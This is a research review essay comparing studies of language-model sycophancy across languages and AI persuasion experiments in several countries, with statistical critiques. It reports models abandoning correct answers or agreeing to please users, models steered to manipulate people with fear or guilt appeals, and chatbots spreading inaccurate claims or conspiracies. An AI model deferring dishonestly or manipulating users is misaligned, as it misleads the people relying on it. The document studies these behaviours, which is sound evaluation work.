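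This could push the rate in either direction. In the three English examples that Shah and colleagues print, the agreeing replies have 22, 18 and 29 words, and the disagreeing replies have 20, 25 and 30. Neither kind is consistently longer, so uneven lengthening would probably add noise to the rates for individual languages rather than raise the rate in all of them. Recomputing the rates with total log-probabilities would help show how much they depend on the normalisation, although totals have their own bias towards shorter replies.

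Copying seems a more likely source of consistent bias, because the agreeing replies tend to repeat the user's words. When a user praises "strict authoritarian governments" over "messy democracies", the agreeing reply contains both phrases and the other contains neither. Language models easily predict repeated text, even if they don't understand it. A long word that the tokenizer has split into ten pieces is especially easy to predict, because after the first piece the model can copy the other nine.

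The bias needn't be large. If Mistral understood nothing in the zero-shot languages, choosing the agreeing reply 57% of the time would produce its score. If it understood half the items and treated those as it does in high-resource languages, it would have to choose the agreeing reply for 86% of the rest. Researchers could check for copying by keeping both replies and reversing the user's opinion. If the user criticised authoritarian governments and the model still preferred the reply praising them, it would not be deferring to the user.

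Translation quality may also contribute. One of the three translation systems handled only high-resource languages, and another handled none of them. Two fluent volunteers reviewed the translations in each language, and their ratings matched 90.2% of the time. This figure measures how often the reviewers agreed, not how many translations they considered good.

Shah and colleagues attribute the higher sycophancy in some languages to the tokenizer. Among general-purpose models, they found more sycophancy in languages with higher "fertility", meaning more tokens per word, and they describe part of this evidence as causal. But their formula counts words by the spaces between them, and Khmer, Lao and Burmese writers don't put spaces between most words, so it can count an entire phrase as one word. Tokenizers also split words into more pieces in languages that were rare in their training text,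 and models tend to understand those languages worst. The correlation would therefore appear even if all the extra agreement came from guessing.

They also report that a statistical model explains the differences between languages much better when it includes language family and script as well as resource tier. But with 10 families and 18 scripts for only 38 languages, the fit would improve a lot even if neither mattered.

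### Knowing the answer and giving it up

Pokharel and Agrawal designed their test to distinguish not knowing an answer from deferring to the user. As in SycEval, they object to a model's answers, in this case to multiple-choice questions. The results fall into four groups, depending on whether the first answer was right and whether the model changed it.

| | Keeps its answer | Changes its answer |
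|---|---|---|
| Right at first | Robust | True sycophancy |
| Wrong at first | Honest uncertainty | Uninformed deference |

Researchers tested Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B and GPT 5.4 mini in six languages. For each language, they used 100 questions from TruthfulQA, which covers common misconceptions, and 100 from GlobalMMLU, which covers school and university subjects. They objected to the models' answers in four ways: saying flatly that the answer was incorrect, claiming that most people disagree, expressing milder doubt, and appealing to emotion. None of the objections suggested another answer.

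The next table shows the rate of true sycophancy, the share of objections to correct answers that made the model change its answer.

| | English | Spanish | French | Russian | Chinese | Japanese | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, TruthfulQA | 51% | 46% | 47% | 53% | 48% | 47% | 49% |
| Qwen, TruthfulQA | 64% | 30% | 46% | 39% | 22% | 10% | 35% |
| GPT, TruthfulQA | 26% | 19% | 24% | 16% | 20% | 23% | 21% |
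| Llama, GlobalMMLU | 68% | 69% | 61% | 73% | 61% | 51% | 64% |
| Qwen, GlobalMMLU | 63% | 40% | 51% | 44% | 32% | 25% | 42% |
| GPT, GlobalMMLU | 25% | 14% | 23% | 22% | 27% | 30% | 23% |

Changes from wrong answers should be counted separately from changes from right ones, because the first reflect a lack of knowledge and the second a failure to keep a correct answer. Llama changed its answer in 65% of all TruthfulQA trials, and nearly two-thirds of those changes followed a wrong answer. Qwen changed its answer in 52% of all GlobalMMLU trials, and more than half of those changes followed a right answer.

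All three models changed wrong answers more often than right ones. On TruthfulQA, Qwen changed 74% of its wrong answers and 36% of its right ones, while GPT changed 64% and 21%, as estimated from the reported cell sizes. An objection therefore works partly as a prompt to check the answer, and the models seem somewhat able to distinguish answers that are likely to be wrong.

The cell called "uninformed deference" is harder to interpret because some 40–45% of the changes in it ended in the correct answer, as most changes did in SycEval. Çelebi, Ezerceli and El Hussieni's PARROT framework has a finer scheme of eight outcomes, which separates self-correction from sycophantic agreement and includes a category for stubborn error. "Stubborn error" may be a better name for some of what Pokharel and Agrawal call "honest uncertainty", since a model that defends a wrong answer isn't necessarily uncertain.

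The "right at first" row also has a problem, because some right answers are lucky guesses, and a model that abandons one isn't giving up an answer it had grounds for. On GlobalMMLU's four-option questions, Llama answered 63% correctly in English and 44% in Japanese. If it guessed at random whenever it couldn't work out the answer, about 20% of its correct answers in English were luck, compared with about 42% in Japanese. Asking each question several times, with the options in a different order each time, would remove many of these cases.

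### Why Qwen gives in most in English

Qwen was most accurate in English on both tests, so a lack of knowledge can't explain why it also gave in most in English. Pokharel and Agrawal don't identify the cause.

Each rate covers only the questions the model got right in that language, so the questions differ between languages. On TruthfulQA, Qwen got 70 right in English and 60 in Japanese. The 60 may have been the easiest questions, and the ones Qwen was surest of. But if all 60 were also among the 70, the other ten account for at most 40 of the 180 times Qwen gave in to an objection in English. On the shared questions, it would still have given in to at least 58% of the objections in English, compared with 10% in Japanese.

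Qwen may also react less to objections in Japanese and repeat its previous answer. If so, it should keep its wrong answers in Japanese too. Comparing how often it changes right and wrong answers in each language would test this explanation.

I think the most natural explanation is that Qwen learned to give in mainly from English conversations. Researchers widely blame sycophancy on training that rewards models for replies people like. If most of that training was in English, the habit of pleasing users could be strongest in English. Shah and colleagues also base their explanation on uneven training, but they assume that it mainly teaches models to refuse. It could easily teach models both to refuse and to please users, so a model with little training in Japanese might refuse fewer bad requests but also give in less when someone objects.

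GPT 5.4 mini is steadier, though Pokharel and Agrawal slightly overstate this when they say that it holds firm across the board. When the user flatly stated that its answer was incorrect, it gave up 39% of its correct answers on TruthfulQA and 48% on GlobalMMLU. The other objections worked only 13–18% of the time, so its low average depends on the mix of objections.

The differences between languages are also hard to interpret with so few questions. Pokharel and Agrawal's margins of error treat the four objections to each question as independent trials. On TruthfulQA this gives 25.6% ± 4.8 in English and 16.4% ± 4.3 in Russian. If a model that keeps its answer to a question after one objection usually keeps it after the others, the real margins could be up to twice as wide, and chance could explain the gap. Qwen's 54-point gap between English and Japanese is far too large to be explained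 by chance.

The evidence linking accuracy to giving in is also weak. Across the six languages, Llama gave in more where it was more accurate, with correlations of 0.82 and 0.83 on the two tests. But each correlation is based on only six data points, and when the researchers used a more careful statistical model, only one of six estimates clearly showed an association.

### When the user suggests an answer

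Ignorance has a different effect when the user proposes a specific wrong answer. Ranaldi and Pucci (2026), in *Learning Multilingual Agentic Policy to Control Sycophancy*, gave three open models wrong answers as hints in 11 languages. On a multiple-choice test, Llama-3-8B followed the hint 44% of the time in English and 59% in the multilingual version. The rate rose from 41% to 54% for Qwen3-8B and from 50% to 59% for Gemma3-12B. All three also followed hints more often in the multilingual version of a mathematics test. These rates are probably inflated, because the researchers selected questions on which a hint had changed the model's answer.

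*Advancing Oversight Reasoning across Languages for Audit Sycophantic Behaviour via X-Agent* (Pucci and Ranaldi, 2025) also reports more sycophancy in other languages than in English, both in mathematics and in questions about disputed territories. Pucci and Ranaldi tested GPT-4o and open models, and suggest that the models' lower ability in other languages may be the cause.

A model could follow hints more often in some languages simply because it knows fewer answers in them. Suppose it always follows the hint when it doesn't know the answer, and a quarter of the time when it does. If it knows 80% of the answers in English, it will follow the hint 40% of the time. If it knows only 50% in Swahili, it will follow the hint 62.5% of the time, although it's no more likely to abandon an answer it knows.

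Gaps in knowledge may not be large between all languages, though. For *Truth Knows No Language*, Calvo Figueras, Sagarzazu and colleagues had professionals translate TruthfulQA into Spanish, Catalan, Galician and Basque. The 12 open models they tested did best in English and worst in Basque, but the differences were smaller than the team had expected. Lack of knowledge is therefore a better explanation for high rates in Lao than for a difference between English and Spanish.

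### Agreement with opinions

It's harder to tell whether agreement is sycophantic when the prompt contains an opinion instead of a factual question. *Investigating the Influence of Language on Sycophantic Behavior of Multilingual LLMs* (Aldahlawi, Rahman and Ahmad, 2026) used 353 opinions from English tweets about abortion, atheism, feminism and climate change. GPT-4o translated the prompts into five languages and judged whether each reply agreed, disagreed or stayed neutral. The table shows the share of replies that agreed.

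| | English | Arabic | Chinese | French | Spanish | Portuguese |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 3% | 21% | 8% | 12% | 4% | 6% |
| GPT-4o mini | 18% | 45% | 18% | 18% | 25% | 10% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 11% | 36% | 43% | 43% | 35% | 2% |

Language clearly affects the replies, but differences in training data or culture don't easily explain the pattern. Spanish and Portuguese are closely related and both have plenty of training text, but Gemini agreed with 35% of the opinions in one and 2% in the other.

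Small differences in translation may be responsible. In the example that Aldahlawi and colleagues print, five versions of the prompt include a question about the model's stance before the list of possible answers, but the Spanish version omits the question. The judge may also have been less reliable in some languages, since fluent speakers checked its labels only in English and Arabic.

This agreement may not be sycophancy, because each prompt attributes the opinion to "one of my friends" without giving the user's own view. Some of the opinions are also reasonable, such as that men and women should have equal rights.

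The researchers looked separately at opinions that a model endorsed in exactly one language. GPT-4o mini endorsed 118 such opinions, 74 of them in Arabic. Across the models, the opinions endorsed only in Arabic were mainly anti-feminist and anti-abortion. This looks more like a tendency to take conservative positions in Arabic than a tendency to agree with any opinion in the prompt. Researchers could distinguish these explanations by prompting the model with each opinion and its opposite, much as Cheng and colleagues did with the two sides of a conflict.

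### Formality and regional varieties

*Beacon* (Pandey, Chopra and colleagues, 2025) introduced an English test in which a model chooses between a sycophantic reply and a more principled one. For *Extending Beacon to Hindi* (2026), Sattigeri wrote 50 prompts each for English and Hindi and tested four open models. The models' sycophancy rates were 0–8% in English and 16–22% in Hindi.

To separate the effects of language and culture, Sattigeri tested one model, Qwen 2.5-Coder-7B, on literal Hindi translations of the prompts as well as culturally adapted ones. The model was sycophantic on none of the 50 English prompts, on one of the literal translations and on eight of the adapted ones. Sattigeri attributes 2 percentage points of the difference to language and 14 to cultural adaptation.

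However, the adaptation mostly made the wording more formal. In several published examples, the only change is that the user says the Hindi equivalent of "I believe" instead of "I think". In another, the literal and adapted versions are identical. So the extra seven sycophantic answers, if they aren't noise, suggest that the model is sensitive to a confident or formal tone, and reveal little about Indian culture.

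The data also seem to need checking. The paper reports agreement between human annotators separately for each model, although their agreement about the prompts shouldn't depend on the model. For all four models, this figure equals 100% minus the sycophancy rate, so it can't be an independent check. The paper reports Llama's sycophancy rate as 21.7% overall but 20% in each of the three categories that make up the test, which is arithmetically impossible. In one factual item, the user correctly states that India has 28 states, so agreeing is little evidence of sycophancy.

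Maraia, Zanzotto and Ranaldi (2026) provide some independent support for the idea that tone matters. *Sounding vs. Being an Expert* separately varied whether users claimed to be experts and whether they wrote in a sophisticated style. For some open models, the style produced more deference than the claimed expertise did. The researchers also found statistically significant differences between regional varieties of Spanish and of Portuguese, which they interpret as a sign that models have absorbed local social norms.

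Comparing varieties of one language is a good way to look for cultural effects, because a model's knowledge should differ less between two varieties of Spanish than between Spanish and Khmer. But some varieties have far more text online than others, so a difference between them might still come from training data rather than cultural norms.

Tone also varies by accident in ordinary translations. Pokharel and Agrawal's Spanish objections address the model informally, with *tú*, while the French ones use the formal *vous*. English doesn't make this distinction, so translators have to choose. If models respond to formality, part of the difference between the Spanish and French results may come from that choice.

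### Why the studies disagree

Shah and colleagues tested the same Qwen and Llama models as Pokharel and Agrawal, so the choice of models explains little of the conflict between their results. The languages explain more, because all six that Pokharel and Agrawal tested belong to Shah and colleagues' high-resource tier. Qwen could easily give in less in Japanese than in English and still agree more in Khmer than in either.

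The tests also reward and penalise incomprehension differently.

| Test | What counts as sycophancy | Score of a model that doesn't understand |
|---|---|---|
| Shah and colleagues | Preferring the agreeing reply of two | About 50%, or more if it favours repeated words |
| Pokharel and Agrawal | Changing a correct answer after an objection | 0% if it repeats its answer, 75% if it guesses again among four options |
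| Ranaldi and Pucci | Giving the wrong answer that the user suggested | 25% if it guesses among four options, up to 100% if it copies the hint |
| Aldahlawi and colleagues | Agreeing, as opposed to disagreeing or staying neutral | About 33% if it picks a stance at random |

A model with poor Japanese could therefore look sycophantic on one test and resistant to pressure on another. Models generally do worse in low-resource languages on tests in which a user invites agreement or suggests an answer, but these are also the tests in which ignorance is most easily mistaken for deference. The evidence that models become more deferential in these languages, rather than just less competent, is still weak.

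None of these tests covers much cultural difference, because most translate English material. Shah and colleagues acknowledge that their prompts miss region-specific forms of sycophancy. Aldahlawi and colleagues' prompts include the opinion that America is not a Christian nation, which all three models endorsed only in Arabic. People who write in Arabic have their own religious and political disputes, and a model might defer to them more or less on those. Studying that would require prompts written by people in each country, but then the questions would differ as well as the language, as they did in the election experiments in the US and Poland.

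### Larger models

Most of the models in these multilingual tests are small and open, with 7 to 24 billion parameters. The newest model tested is GPT 5.4 mini. Shah and colleagues used small open models partly because their method needs token probabilities, which companies don't release. They also argue that people with poor internet connections are more likely to run small models on their own devices. That's a good reason to test small models, but the results may not apply to large commercial ones.

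Larger models should understand more languages, which would reduce the guessing. Reasoning before answering also seems to reduce sycophancy. When Pokharel and Agrawal told Qwen to reason briefly in English first, its average rate of true sycophancy on GlobalMMLU fell from 42% to 8%. GPT 5.4 mini's rate on TruthfulQA fell from 21% to 3%. Models that reason by default may therefore show much smaller differences between languages than the models in these tests.

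However, Sattigeri notes that Pandey and colleagues found more sycophancy in more capable models on the English test. If that trend continues, a large model might be able to answer correctly in Lao but still abandon the right answer. To show whether this happens, developers could report in each new model's system card how often the model answers correctly in each language and how often it abandons a correct answer.

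## Persuasion experiments with participants in several countries

Two large projects recruited people in several countries to measure directly whether AI changes their minds, which testing a model's behaviour in Lao or Hindi can't show. Google DeepMind's manipulation study covered the UK, the US and India, and Lin and colleagues ran election experiments in the US, Canada and Poland. Only Lin and colleagues report how much the AI persuaded people in each country.

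### Google DeepMind's nine studies

Akbulut and colleagues ran nine studies of Gemini 3 Pro, one for each of three kinds of decision in each of three countries. They recruited 3,590 people in the UK, 3,749 in the US and 2,762 in India through crowd-work platforms.

Participants first gave an opinion on a scale from 0 to 100. In the public policy studies, they rated their support for a national policy, such as a single minimum wage for all of India. In the finance studies, they divided an imaginary sum between a safe fund and a risky one. In the health studies, they stated a preference between two dietary supplements.

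The researchers then randomly assigned about a third of the participants to each of three conditions. The control group turned over information cards that favoured one side. The other two groups chatted for at least five turns with the model, which had a hidden goal, such as winning support for the policy. In the "explicit steering" group, the researchers also told the model to use manipulative techniques, such as appeals to fear or guilt. In the "non-explicit steering" group, they gave it only the goal and told it not to deceive anyone.

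Afterwards, everyone gave their opinion again. People who started on the opposite side from the model or the cards counted as flipped if they crossed the midpoint of the scale. People who started neutral or on the same side counted as strengthened if they moved at least half the remaining distance to the end of the scale, for example from 60 to 80.

Participants also had two chances to act on their final opinion. The first was a free action, such as signing a petition or asking to speak to an adviser. The second was to use their bonus payment: they could donate some of it to a campaign group, invest it in their chosen funds, or give it up for a trial of the supplement. Participants learned at the end that the campaign groups, funds and supplements were fictitious.

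The table shows how often each outcome occurred, with the three countries combined.

| | Cards | AI, non-explicit steering | AI, explicit steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy: flipped | 31% | 46% | 49% |
| Policy: strengthened | 47% | 55% | 56% |
| Policy: signed a petition | 34% | 39% | 40% |
| Policy: donated | 12% | 15% | 15% |
| Finance: flipped | 35% | 62% | 65% |
| Finance: strengthened | 17% | 42% | 49% |
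| Finance: asked for an adviser | 17% | 19% | 20% |
| Finance: invested the bonus | 52% | 60% | 62% |
| Health: flipped | 46% | 41% | 55% |
| Health: strengthened | 58% | 50% | 59% |
| Health: asked for an adviser | 20% | 21% | 21% |
| Health: gave up some of the bonus | 10% | 10% | 11% |

Akbulut and colleagues report these effects as odds ratios. The odds of an outcome are the number of people who had it divided by the number who didn't. In the policy studies, 232 of 508 people flipped after talking to the non-explicitly steered model, compared with 174 of 553 who read the cards, so the odds ratio is

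(232 / 276) / (174 / 379) ≈ 1.83.

A ratio of 1 would mean that the AI did no better than the cards. The 95% confidence interval runs from 1.43 to 2.35, which excludes 1, so chance is a poor explanation. The share of people who flipped rose from 31% to 46%, an increase of about 45%, not the 83% that a ratio of 1.83 might suggest.

The AI had its largest effects in finance, where the odds ratio for strengthened beliefs reached 4.76. In health, the model that was not explicitly steered was worse than the cards at strengthening beliefs, perhaps partly because the health cards were unusually persuasive. These cards, which the researchers presented as reviews from a focus group, strengthened the beliefs of 58% of readers, compared with 17% for the finance cards. Participants also found the model less knowledgeable and more repetitive on health.

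Explicit steering raised the share of the model's replies containing a manipulative cue from 8.8% to 30.3%, according to an automated judge, but the two AI conditions did not differ significantly in persuasiveness on any of the four policy outcomes.

### How the three countries compared

The researchers tested whether each outcome was equally common in India, the UK and the US. They ran 12 tests, one for each of four outcomes in three domains, and found a significant difference in all 12. In pairwise comparisons, India differed significantly from the UK or the US in 22 of 24 cases.

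The UK and the US were more like each other than either was like India. According to the paper's main text, 9 of 14 comparisons between the UK and the US were not significant. However, only 12 such comparisons are possible, and the appendix lists seven of them as non-significant. India differs most under either count.

On policy and health, Indian participants strengthened their beliefs less often than the others but were more likely to take action. Americans were more likely than Britons to strengthen their policy beliefs and to donate.

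Akbulut and colleagues conclude that AI developers should test for manipulation where people will use a system, because findings from one country may not generalise to another. The advice is sensible, but the paper's comparisons between countries support it only weakly.

### What the country tests leave out

These tests combine all three conditions, including the one in which people only read cards, so they compare how common each outcome was, whatever caused it. They provide little evidence about the AI's effect, as an example with invented numbers shows. In the example, as in the real study, two-thirds of the participants talk to an AI and the rest read cards.

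| | Flipped after cards | Flipped after AI | Effect of the AI | Flipped overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Country E | 30% | 36% | 6 points | 34% |
| Country F | 50% | 56% | 6 points | 54% |
| Country G | 40% | 40% | 0 points | 40% |
| Country H | 30% | 45% | 15 points | 40% |

A test on the last column would find a large difference between E and F, where the AI has the same effect, and no difference between G and H, although the AI is persuasive only in H. So the contrast between India and the other two countries doesn't show that the AI affected Indians differently, because Indian participants may just sign more petitions, with or without an AI's encouragement. The similarity of the UK and the US also doesn't show that the AI affected participants there equally.

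To find out, the researchers would need the condition-by-country interaction, which is the difference between two countries' treatment effects. They could estimate it with a regression for the log of the odds:

log odds = a + b × AI + c × India + d × (AI × India).

Here "AI" is 1 for people who talked to the model and 0 for people who read cards, and "India" is 1 for participants in India and 0 for those in the comparison country, such as the UK. c is the difference between Indian and British card readers, and d is how much the AI's effect differs between the two countries. If the odds ratio for the AI were 2.0 in the UK and 1.5 in India, d would be the log of 1.5 / 2.0, or about −0.29. The claim that the AI's effect generalises depends on d, but the pooled tests can give a significant result because of c alone.

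Even then, the answer would depend on how the researchers measured the effect. An odds ratio of 2 could mean a rise from 10% to 18% in one country and from 50% to 67% in another. The effect is the same in both countries if we compare odds ratios, but about twice as large in the second if we compare percentage points. Percentage points seem more useful to a regulator who wants to know how many people an AI might mislead.

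The paper's appendix lists all 24 of its main tests. Each involves either the condition or the country, so none tests whether the condition's effect differs between countries. The team has since revised the paper to correct a data-filtering error, but the revised version doesn't include such a test either. Readers can't calculate this interaction because the published counts combine the three countries. King (2026), in *Protecting people from harmful manipulation*, announced that Google DeepMind was releasing the materials needed to repeat the study, and the paper says that the team also aims to release its data. The data might not settle the matter, because there are fewer than 200 people per condition in each country for policy flips. With samples that small, one country's odds ratio would have to be nearly twice another's to distinguish the difference from chance.

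Because the published results combine the countries, they don't strictly show that the non-explicitly steered model persuaded participants in India at all. It increased flips by 14 percentage points overall, but only 28% of the participants in the policy studies were in India. The effect could have been about 14 points in every country, or 20 points in the UK and the US and none in India, though the second possibility seems unlikely.

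### Different questions in different countries

An interaction would still not isolate culture, because the researchers adapted the tasks to each country. Indians discussed farm subsidies, the minimum wage and the legal status of gig workers. Americans discussed public broadcasting and work requirements for Medicaid, while Britons discussed high-speed rail and taxes on private schools. The only shared topic was live facial recognition, which Americans and Britons both discussed. Their cards on it make nearly the same arguments, so results for that topic alone would give a fairer comparison between the two countries.

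The funds also differed. In a bad year, the safe fund could lose about 2% in the British and American versions and about 5% in the Indian one. British and American participants read that they could lose half of their bonus by investing it, while Indian participants read that they could lose "part or all" of it, although the payout table shows a loss of half in every country. If Indian participants were more reluctant to invest, this wording could be part of the reason.

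In the policy studies, participants could donate from a bonus of $3, £3 or ₹180, and these sums are hard to equate. At market exchange rates, ₹180 is worth about $2, but it buys considerably more in India than $2 does in the US. The researchers could therefore have matched the bonuses by exchange value or by purchasing power, but not both.

The health studies give the clearest comparison between countries, because the appendix prints only one set of supplements and reviews. Results in India differed from those in both other countries on all four health outcomes. Different materials therefore probably don't explain all the differences between countries, although participants chose whether to hear about sleep, digestion or inflammation, and those choices may have differed by country.

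The definition of a flip could also create differences between countries. Suppose an AI moves everybody 15 points towards its side. Somebody who starts at 40 ends at 55 and counts as flipped, while somebody who starts at 20 ends at 35 and doesn't. If people in one country prefer the ends of the scale, fewer of them will flip even though the AI moved them just as far. A control group doesn't solve this, because the number of extra flips in the AI group also depends on where people started. Reporting the average change in points, by condition and country, would at least avoid this problem.

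### Three national elections

Lin and colleagues published a separate treatment effect for each country. Their participants rated their preference between two leading candidates from 0 to 100, talked to a chatbot that argued for one of them, and rated their preference again. The effect is the difference in preference between people who talked to opposing chatbots. The table also shows how much more likely people said they were to vote if their chatbot had argued for their own candidate rather than the rival.

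| | United States | Canada | Poland |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 2,306 | 1,530 | 2,118 |
| Candidates | Harris, Trump | Carney, Poilievre | Trzaskowski, Nawrocki |
| Gap in candidate preference | 2.9 points | 10.0 points | 9.9 points |
| 95% confidence interval | 2.0 to 3.7 | 7.5 to 12.6 | 6.7 to 13.2 |
| Likelihood of voting, first candidate's supporters | +2.1 | +0.5 (not significant) | +4.4 |
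| Likelihood of voting, second candidate's supporters | +2.2 | +1.6 (not significant) | −2.0 (not significant) |

The Canadian and Polish figures are for the standard chatbots, which were free to use facts and evidence.

These results can be used to calculate the interactions missing from the Google DeepMind study. The effect on candidate preference was 7.2 points larger in Canada than in the US (95% confidence interval 4.5 to 9.8) and 7.1 points larger in Poland than in the US (3.7 to 10.4). The estimated effects in Canada and Poland differed by only 0.1 points, but the interval runs from about −4 to 4, so the true effects could still differ by several points.

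The UK experiments by Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues provide a benchmark, but they measured persuasion differently. One version of GPT-4o moved British participants 11.76 points relative to a control group. Lin and colleagues report gaps that combine the effects of two chatbots arguing in opposite directions. Each of their Canadian and Polish chatbots moved people about 5 points from their original position, so the 10-point gap in Canada represents an effect roughly half the size of the British one. The comparison is only approximate, because the British participants discussed political issues and the others discussed candidates.

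### Culture or the election

Culture does not explain well why the effect was small among Americans. By most accounts, Canadians are culturally closer to Americans than to Poles, yet they responded to the chatbots as Poles did.

The election itself seems more important. Most American voters already had firm opinions of Donald Trump and Kamala Harris. Lin and colleagues estimated the effect with a regression that relies mainly on people's preferences before the chat. It explains 94% of the variation in final preferences in the US, compared with roughly 80% in Canada and Poland. Party loyalty would also produce this pattern. According to Science in Poland, a Polish news service, the pro-Trump chatbot moved likely Harris voters by 2.3 points and the pro-Harris chatbot moved likely Trump voters by 3.9.

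An experiment on a less familiar question found much larger effects among Americans. About 500 people in Massachusetts talked to a chatbot about a ballot measure to legalise psychedelics. Among the 193 who had no extreme opinion beforehand, those who heard the case for voting yes ended up 22.7 points more supportive than those who heard the case for voting no. That is about eight times the gap between the pro-Trump and pro-Harris chatbots. The difference is partly due to leaving out people with firm views, but strong opponents of the measure also moved by 14.8 points compared with a control group.

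Effects therefore varied more between two votes in the US than between national elections in three countries. If the ballot measure had been the only US vote that Lin and colleagues tested, Americans would have looked like the most persuadable of the three nationalities.

Party loyalty depends partly on culture, because a country's history and institutions influence how strongly its people identify with parties. But party loyalty can also change within a few years, and it may matter for votes on presidents but not for votes on psychedelics. A researcher who attributes the small American effect to national character would wrongly expect the same effect on every topic.

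Differences in the experiments could also have contributed to the gap, but only a little. Some American conversations were about the candidates' personalities and others about their policies, whereas Canadians and Poles discussed the policy issue that mattered most to them. The American effect differed by about 1.9 points between the two kinds of conversation, so the more persuasive kind alone would have produced an effect of about 3.8 points, far below 10.

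Lin and colleagues also looked for characteristics that predicted who would be persuaded. In Canada, the most important was general trust in AI, and people who trusted AI more were persuaded more. In Poland it was age, and older people were persuaded less. Two countries could therefore show different average effects because one sample was older or trusted AI more. The researchers call these analyses exploratory, so they are a reason to measure age and trust in every country, but they don't establish either as a cause.

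### Which outcomes move

The chatbots affected different outcomes in different countries. In the US, they changed preferences only slightly, but made supporters of the candidate they promoted somewhat more likely to say they would vote. In Canada, they changed preferences a lot and had no clear effect on turnout. In Poland, they increased intended turnout only among Trzaskowski's supporters.

Some of this is probably a ceiling effect, because in most of these groups at least half of the people already rated their likelihood of voting at 100 and could not go higher. Among Trump supporters in the US who started below 100, those who talked to the pro-Trump chatbot ended up 4.0 points higher than those who talked to the pro-Harris one. Among those who started at 100, the gap was only 0.8 points. Effects on turnout could therefore differ between countries just because some have more committed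 voters.

The experiments also provide a rare test of whether models keep the same ranking across countries. In Canada, the gap between the opposing chatbots was 11.0 points with a GPT model and 10.6 with one from the Chinese company DeepSeek. In Poland, the order was reversed, with 7.6 points for GPT and 11.3 for DeepSeek. The difference between the models is not statistically significant in either country, and neither is the change in that difference between countries. The results are therefore equally consistent with a ranking that stays the same and one that reverses.

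### Arguments built on facts

Experiments in the UK, the US, Canada and Poland have found that chatbots can persuade people and that they are more persuasive when they use evidence. When Lin and colleagues told some of the chatbots to avoid facts, evidence and reasoned argument, the effect on candidate preference fell from 10.0 points to 4.2 in Canada and from 9.9 to 2.2 in Poland.

The British results agree. Scientific American's *AI Chatbots Are Shockingly Good at Political Persuasion* reports that models became more persuasive as they made more factual claims, and that the largest gains came from training and instructing them to present evidence. Giving the chatbot information about the participant had only a slight influence in the UK. In Poland, chatbots that didn't personalise their arguments were 1.6 points less persuasive, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

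Telling a chatbot to avoid facts is an imprecise way to test the effect of information, because it also rules out reasoned argument and may make the chatbot sound evasive. But a different kind of experiment also suggests that information matters. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with professional canvassers and championship debaters, among others, in 18,978 conversations. The AI was reliably more persuasive. When the researchers limited it to human typing speeds and message lengths, experts who had received coaching could match it. This suggests that much of the AI's advantage came from how much information it could deliver.

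Inaccurate information can also persuade people. In all three countries that Lin and colleagues studied, the chatbots that supported right-leaning candidates made more inaccurate claims, as Scientific American also reports. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026), 3,996 Americans discussed a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with a model that argued for or against it. The model could substantially raise belief as well as lower it. Telling it to use only accurate information sharply reduced its ability to promote conspiracies.

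That safeguard may not work equally well everywhere. Instructing a model to be accurate helps only if it has the relevant facts, and models tend to have fewer facts about events and institutions that get little coverage in their training data. A chatbot might correct a false story about an American election but repeat a similar one about a local election in Laos. Costello and colleagues recruited only Americans, so testing this would require conspiracy theories from several countries.

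### Chinese and American chatbots

Many people use chatbots built by foreign companies, and they might resist a chatbot they see as an outsider. *The persuasive power of large language models does not depend on their perceived national origin* (2026) reports an experiment that varied which nationality participants believed the model had. Participants moved towards the AI's position by about the same amount in every condition. The researchers used equivalence tests, which can provide evidence that a difference is small, so the result is stronger than a failure to find a difference.

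Before the conversation, participants placed less human-like trust in the model they believed was Chinese: they were less inclined to see it as sincere or principled. But greater human-like trust predicted less movement towards the AI's position, while greater trust in how well the model functioned predicted more. A survey that combined both kinds of trust into one score could therefore be a poor guide to persuasion. The researchers offer these links as a hypothesis, since they didn't randomly assign people to trust the model.

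### Beyond these countries and the laboratory

Neither of the two large projects covers East Asia, Africa or Latin America, and the Hong Kong experiment on moral values was too small to make up for this. India is the only non-Western country in either project, and the Indian participants were crowdworkers. If the experiment was in English, as the printed materials suggest, most Indians could not have taken part.

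The results may also depend on how people come to talk about politics with an AI. Lin and colleagues' participants knew that the chatbot would try to persuade them (Nature Asia, 2025). In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Kalla (2026) gave some of 3,160 people a chatbot that argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up naturally. After eight weeks, their attitudes had shifted by 0.034 standard deviations, compared with 0.36 after a single, openly persuasive conversation.

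Kalla concludes that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracies, because chatbots can't force users into persuasive conversations. How often people choose to have them may differ by country. If 20% of voters in one country ask a chatbot to argue for a candidate, and 5% do so in another, there will be four times as much persuasion per voter in the first country even if each conversation has the same effect. Experiments that assign every participant to a conversation can't detect this difference.

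## Reliance experiments in several languages and countries

A chatbot can mislead people without trying to persuade them, because they may accept a wrong answer to a factual question, especially if it sounds certain. People express certainty differently in different languages, so the same mistake may be more convincing in one language than in another.

In *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages*, Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou (2025) measured how often models sound sure when they are wrong, and then how often people accept replies that sound sure.

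### How sure the models sounded

The researchers gave 7,494 multiple-choice questions on school and university subjects to GPT-4o and two versions of Llama 3.1, in English, French, German, Japanese and Mandarin. Models' answers rarely include epistemic markers (phrases that signal certainty or doubt, such as "it's definitely" or "I think") unless prompted, so each prompt contained ten sample answers that included them.

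Three crowdworkers per language then rated the certainty of GPT-4o's phrases from 1 to 7. The researchers classed ratings of 1–2 as weak, 3–5 as moderate and 6–7 as strong. In Japanese, 59% of GPT-4o's markers were weak, compared with 4% in English. Strong markers made up 42% in English, 53% in German and 80% in Mandarin. These results fit earlier linguistic research cited by Rathi and colleagues, in which Japanese speakers routinely hedged and German and Mandarin speakers preferred stronger phrases.

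The same phrase can fall into different classes across languages. "I think it's X" counts as weak in Japanese but moderate in German, and "it's probably X" counts as weak in German but moderate in French. This is reasonable because a phrase's force depends on the language. But if Japanese raters avoided the top of the scale, only the most emphatic Japanese phrases would count as strong, and people would rely on those more. The researchers chose raters whose answers matched the researchers' own baseline coding, which reduces this risk, but the raters still agreed with each other only moderately at best.

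### Relying on a confident mistake

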